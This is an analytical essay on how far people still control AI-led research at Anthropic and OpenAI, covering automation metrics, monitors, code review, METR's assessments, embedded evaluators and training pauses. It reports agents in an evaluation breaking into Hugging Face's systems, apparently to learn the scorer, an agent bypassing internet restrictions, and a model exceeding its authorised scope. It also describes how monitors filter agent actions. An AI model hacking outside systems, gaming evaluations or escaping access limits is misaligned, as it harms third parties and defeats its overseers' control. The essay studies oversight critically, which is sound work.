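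The agent measured success by how often the trained model favoured the better answer in pairs it hadn't seen. The untrained model scores 0.500 by definition. After eight hours, the agent's final choice scored 0.492. The agent had reached 0.508 once but couldn't reproduce it. Early on, it had noted that it should try LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but it never did in the remaining 40 experiments.

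A researcher then opened a conversation with the same AI, asked it to review the results and propose something new, and briefly checked its suggestions. This took about five minutes. The AI proposed LoRA and cleaner training data, which scored 0.628, and then a variation that scored 0.648.

In a blind comparison of the models' answers, 305 Prolific participants preferred the two models from the automated loop to the untrained one about 52% of the time, which is within the range of chance. They preferred the two models from the conversation 66% and 60% of the time, so the improvement from the conversation wasn't just a quirk of the automated score.

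This is one run on one task, and Prolific says it wasn't a controlled experiment. A second automated run might have tried LoRA without being prompted. The improvement also may not have needed a person. The researcher didn't suggest LoRA or any other technique, and Prolific says anyone with experience running agents could have given the same prompt. Prolific suggests building regular reviews into the loop as a follow-up, but hasn't tested this. If a timer that sent the same message every ten experiments worked as well, a simple script could have done what the researcher did.

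## AI companies where AI leads the research

Companies that build AI now use it for much of their own research. The work is nearly all software, so an AI agent can write the code for an experiment, start the run, watch it and summarise the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had worked fewer hours in total than its people. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

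AI has therefore taken over most of the execution, which makes choosing, interpreting and releasing more important. Both companies have published figures relevant to these three roles.

### What Anthropic means by "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Four of the levels matter here:

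- AL0: AI has no part in the work.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without any person.

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none of it was at AL5.

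"Leads" describes who does a task, not who picked it. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run became unstable and reads its answer the next day, that could count as AL4 even though she chose the question. If she only assigned tasks that Claude had suggested, that could also count as AL4, even though Claude would then be choosing. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how much of the choosing Claude does. "Supervises" is as vague as the "review points" in King's levels of autonomy, since it covers both reading every step and glancing at the final summary.

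Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. If those ratings are wrong about how much direction people gave, the figure could be too high or too low. The increase since February is more reliable, as long as the models applied the same standard to both months.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI, people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they decide on scaling, pausing and deployment.

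OpenAI offers some evidence for this. It sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. But token share is a poor measure of who chooses the research. If an agent chooses an experiment in ten tokens and then writes 10,000 tokens of code to run it, planning is only about 0.1% of its output.

OpenAI also counted human interventions over six months. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one. Some of those tasks would presumably have failed without it, so people were contributing to the research. In the other successful tasks, nobody intervened after the researcher set the task, so a script that never intervened would have done as well as she did from that point.

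This figure can't show whether people would stop a bad experiment. Supplying a missing file and correcting a serious mistake each count as one intervention. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it probably leaves out those a researcher stopped for being harmful or pointless. Stopping such tasks is the kind of intervention that matters most for the replacement test.

Researchers may also have less reason to overrule the AI as it improves. According to gentic.news's summary of an Anthropic paper, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that is right, a researcher who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones would do best to accept them all, which would make her role nominal. One who could always tell would still improve on the AI's choice in up to 36% of cases. But the comparison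 covers only how useful the steps were, and a person who is worse at choosing useful steps might still be better at recognising a dangerous one.

Some outside evidence suggests that people's choices still matter to progress. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Replacing Anthropic's researchers with automatic approval would therefore probably make its research worse. The two companies' public figures don't show whether it would also make the research more dangerous, because they leave out how often researchers refuse an experiment that an agent proposes, and why.

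### Harm during a test

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

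The harm happened before there was a result to interpret or a product to approve. Companies run evaluations like this one partly to decide whether a model is safe to release, so even a very strict release committee would still have been waiting for the results when the harm occurred. About 500 agents took no part, but the attack continued because the others didn't need them.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. People at OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but they learned what was happening a week after the attack ended. As far as the public accounts show, nobody was approving the agents' individual actions, so in effect approval at the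 execution stage was already automatic.

Automated monitors can act faster. At Anthropic, one checks every agent action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. This solves the timing problem, but the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through.

A second system examines what agents have already done. Mint reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Reviewers can catch only problems that the software has ranked near the top, and only after the agent has acted. They might still prevent a repeat, but Anthropic's figures don't include what the reviewers decided or whether their decisions changed anything.

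### Review as the slowest step

Anthropic's human code reviewers can't keep up with its agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review now constrains the company's work, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

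Suppose review takes 20% of the time a project needs, and AI makes the other 80% ten times faster. The project now takes

0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28

of its original time, and review accounts for 71% of what remains. Before the speed-up, halving the review would have shortened the project by 10%. Now it would shorten it by 36%. The faster the agents become, the more a company gains by cutting back on the step where people check them.

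The delay at least suggests that people still review the code, since code that nobody had to check wouldn't have to wait. But a reviewer can be slow and still approve everything. The experts who graded papers for Kirgis and colleagues had only two to judge, whereas people could read only a small part of an AI workforce's output, so it is important that they read the right parts. Anthropic could test whether they do by planting errors in code awaiting review.

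### What METR could see at Anthropic

The best public example of outsiders interpreting an AI company's evidence is METR's May 2026 review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one, and recommended a larger survey and other sources of evidence.

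For the next report, in August, METR saw a private version of the report and a great deal of internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated how much the research was speeding up.

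METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

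Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not what the material was.

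Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. The possible danger is a serious reason not to publish, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding the details, and it made the decision alone.

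METR had much better information than most outside reviewers but no power to stop anything. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic would have trained or used its models differently if METR had reported "no objections". The public would have known less, which could matter if someone with more power acts on that information. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report.

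### Have the embedded evaluators arrived?

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman quickly said that OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. They could verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Much like the employees who reported Theranos, they would have the power to find things out and tell people about them.

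Both companies have started, but with different levels of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This arrangement is separate from the 11-week study. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved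 list.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the four organisations credible, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since assessors who need approval to talk to most employees don't have an employee's access.

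Employees also need to feel safe talking to the evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators with good formal access could still not hear about the most important problems.

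It is too early to apply the replacement test to either programme. In a convincing case, the company would change a planned training run or release because an evaluator had found a problem.

### Unreleased models at work

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The release decision was a real constraint on what reached customers, because automatic approval would have put the model on the market. But it didn't prevent OpenAI from building on the model, and the company reportedly intended to use the base model, the version from before the later stages of training, for further training.

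Anthropic's models can contribute to its development work before they are released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased models, three of which the company finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR warns that such estimates are hard to interpret, but even a much smaller gain would mean that unreleased models were helping to build their successors.

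The release role therefore has to include internal use. A public release gives outsiders a chance to find problems, and customers can refuse to buy. When a company uses a model for its own research, its staff may be the only people who know there is a decision to make. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether anyone there has refused to let a new model do research, so it is impossible to tell how much control over internal use constrains its AI.

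OpenAI has published one example of an internal restriction. On 7 August, it confined the first Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

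The restriction changed which model the researchers used. That was a real improvement if the danger came from Astra itself, but moving the computers to other models would have achieved very little if the danger came from the overall speed of AI research. OpenAI notes that computing power freed by new controls will be put to other uses.

### Pausing the training

Pausing training acts earlier than refusing to release a model, because it can prevent a more capable model from existing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some other research continued, and most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

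OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. An AI needs tools to do research on its own, so this pause, unlike the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, also stops a model from running experiments inside the company.

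These pauses pass the replacement test more clearly than anything else the two companies have disclosed, because the training would have continued if approval had been automatic. But both pauses followed incidents, so they are better evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop the research than that those leaders would recognise a dangerous run beforehand.

Pausing also becomes harder as rivals advance, because a company that pauses would fall further behind. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argues one company pausing alone would only change who was in the lead, and that it wants a way for companies in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others are doing so. On 12 September, in the middle of METR's study, Amodei urged the industry to slow down, when his own company's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate. As chief executive, he presumably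 had the formal authority to slow Anthropic down by himself, but he had little reason to use it if he believed that this would only hand the lead to a less careful company.
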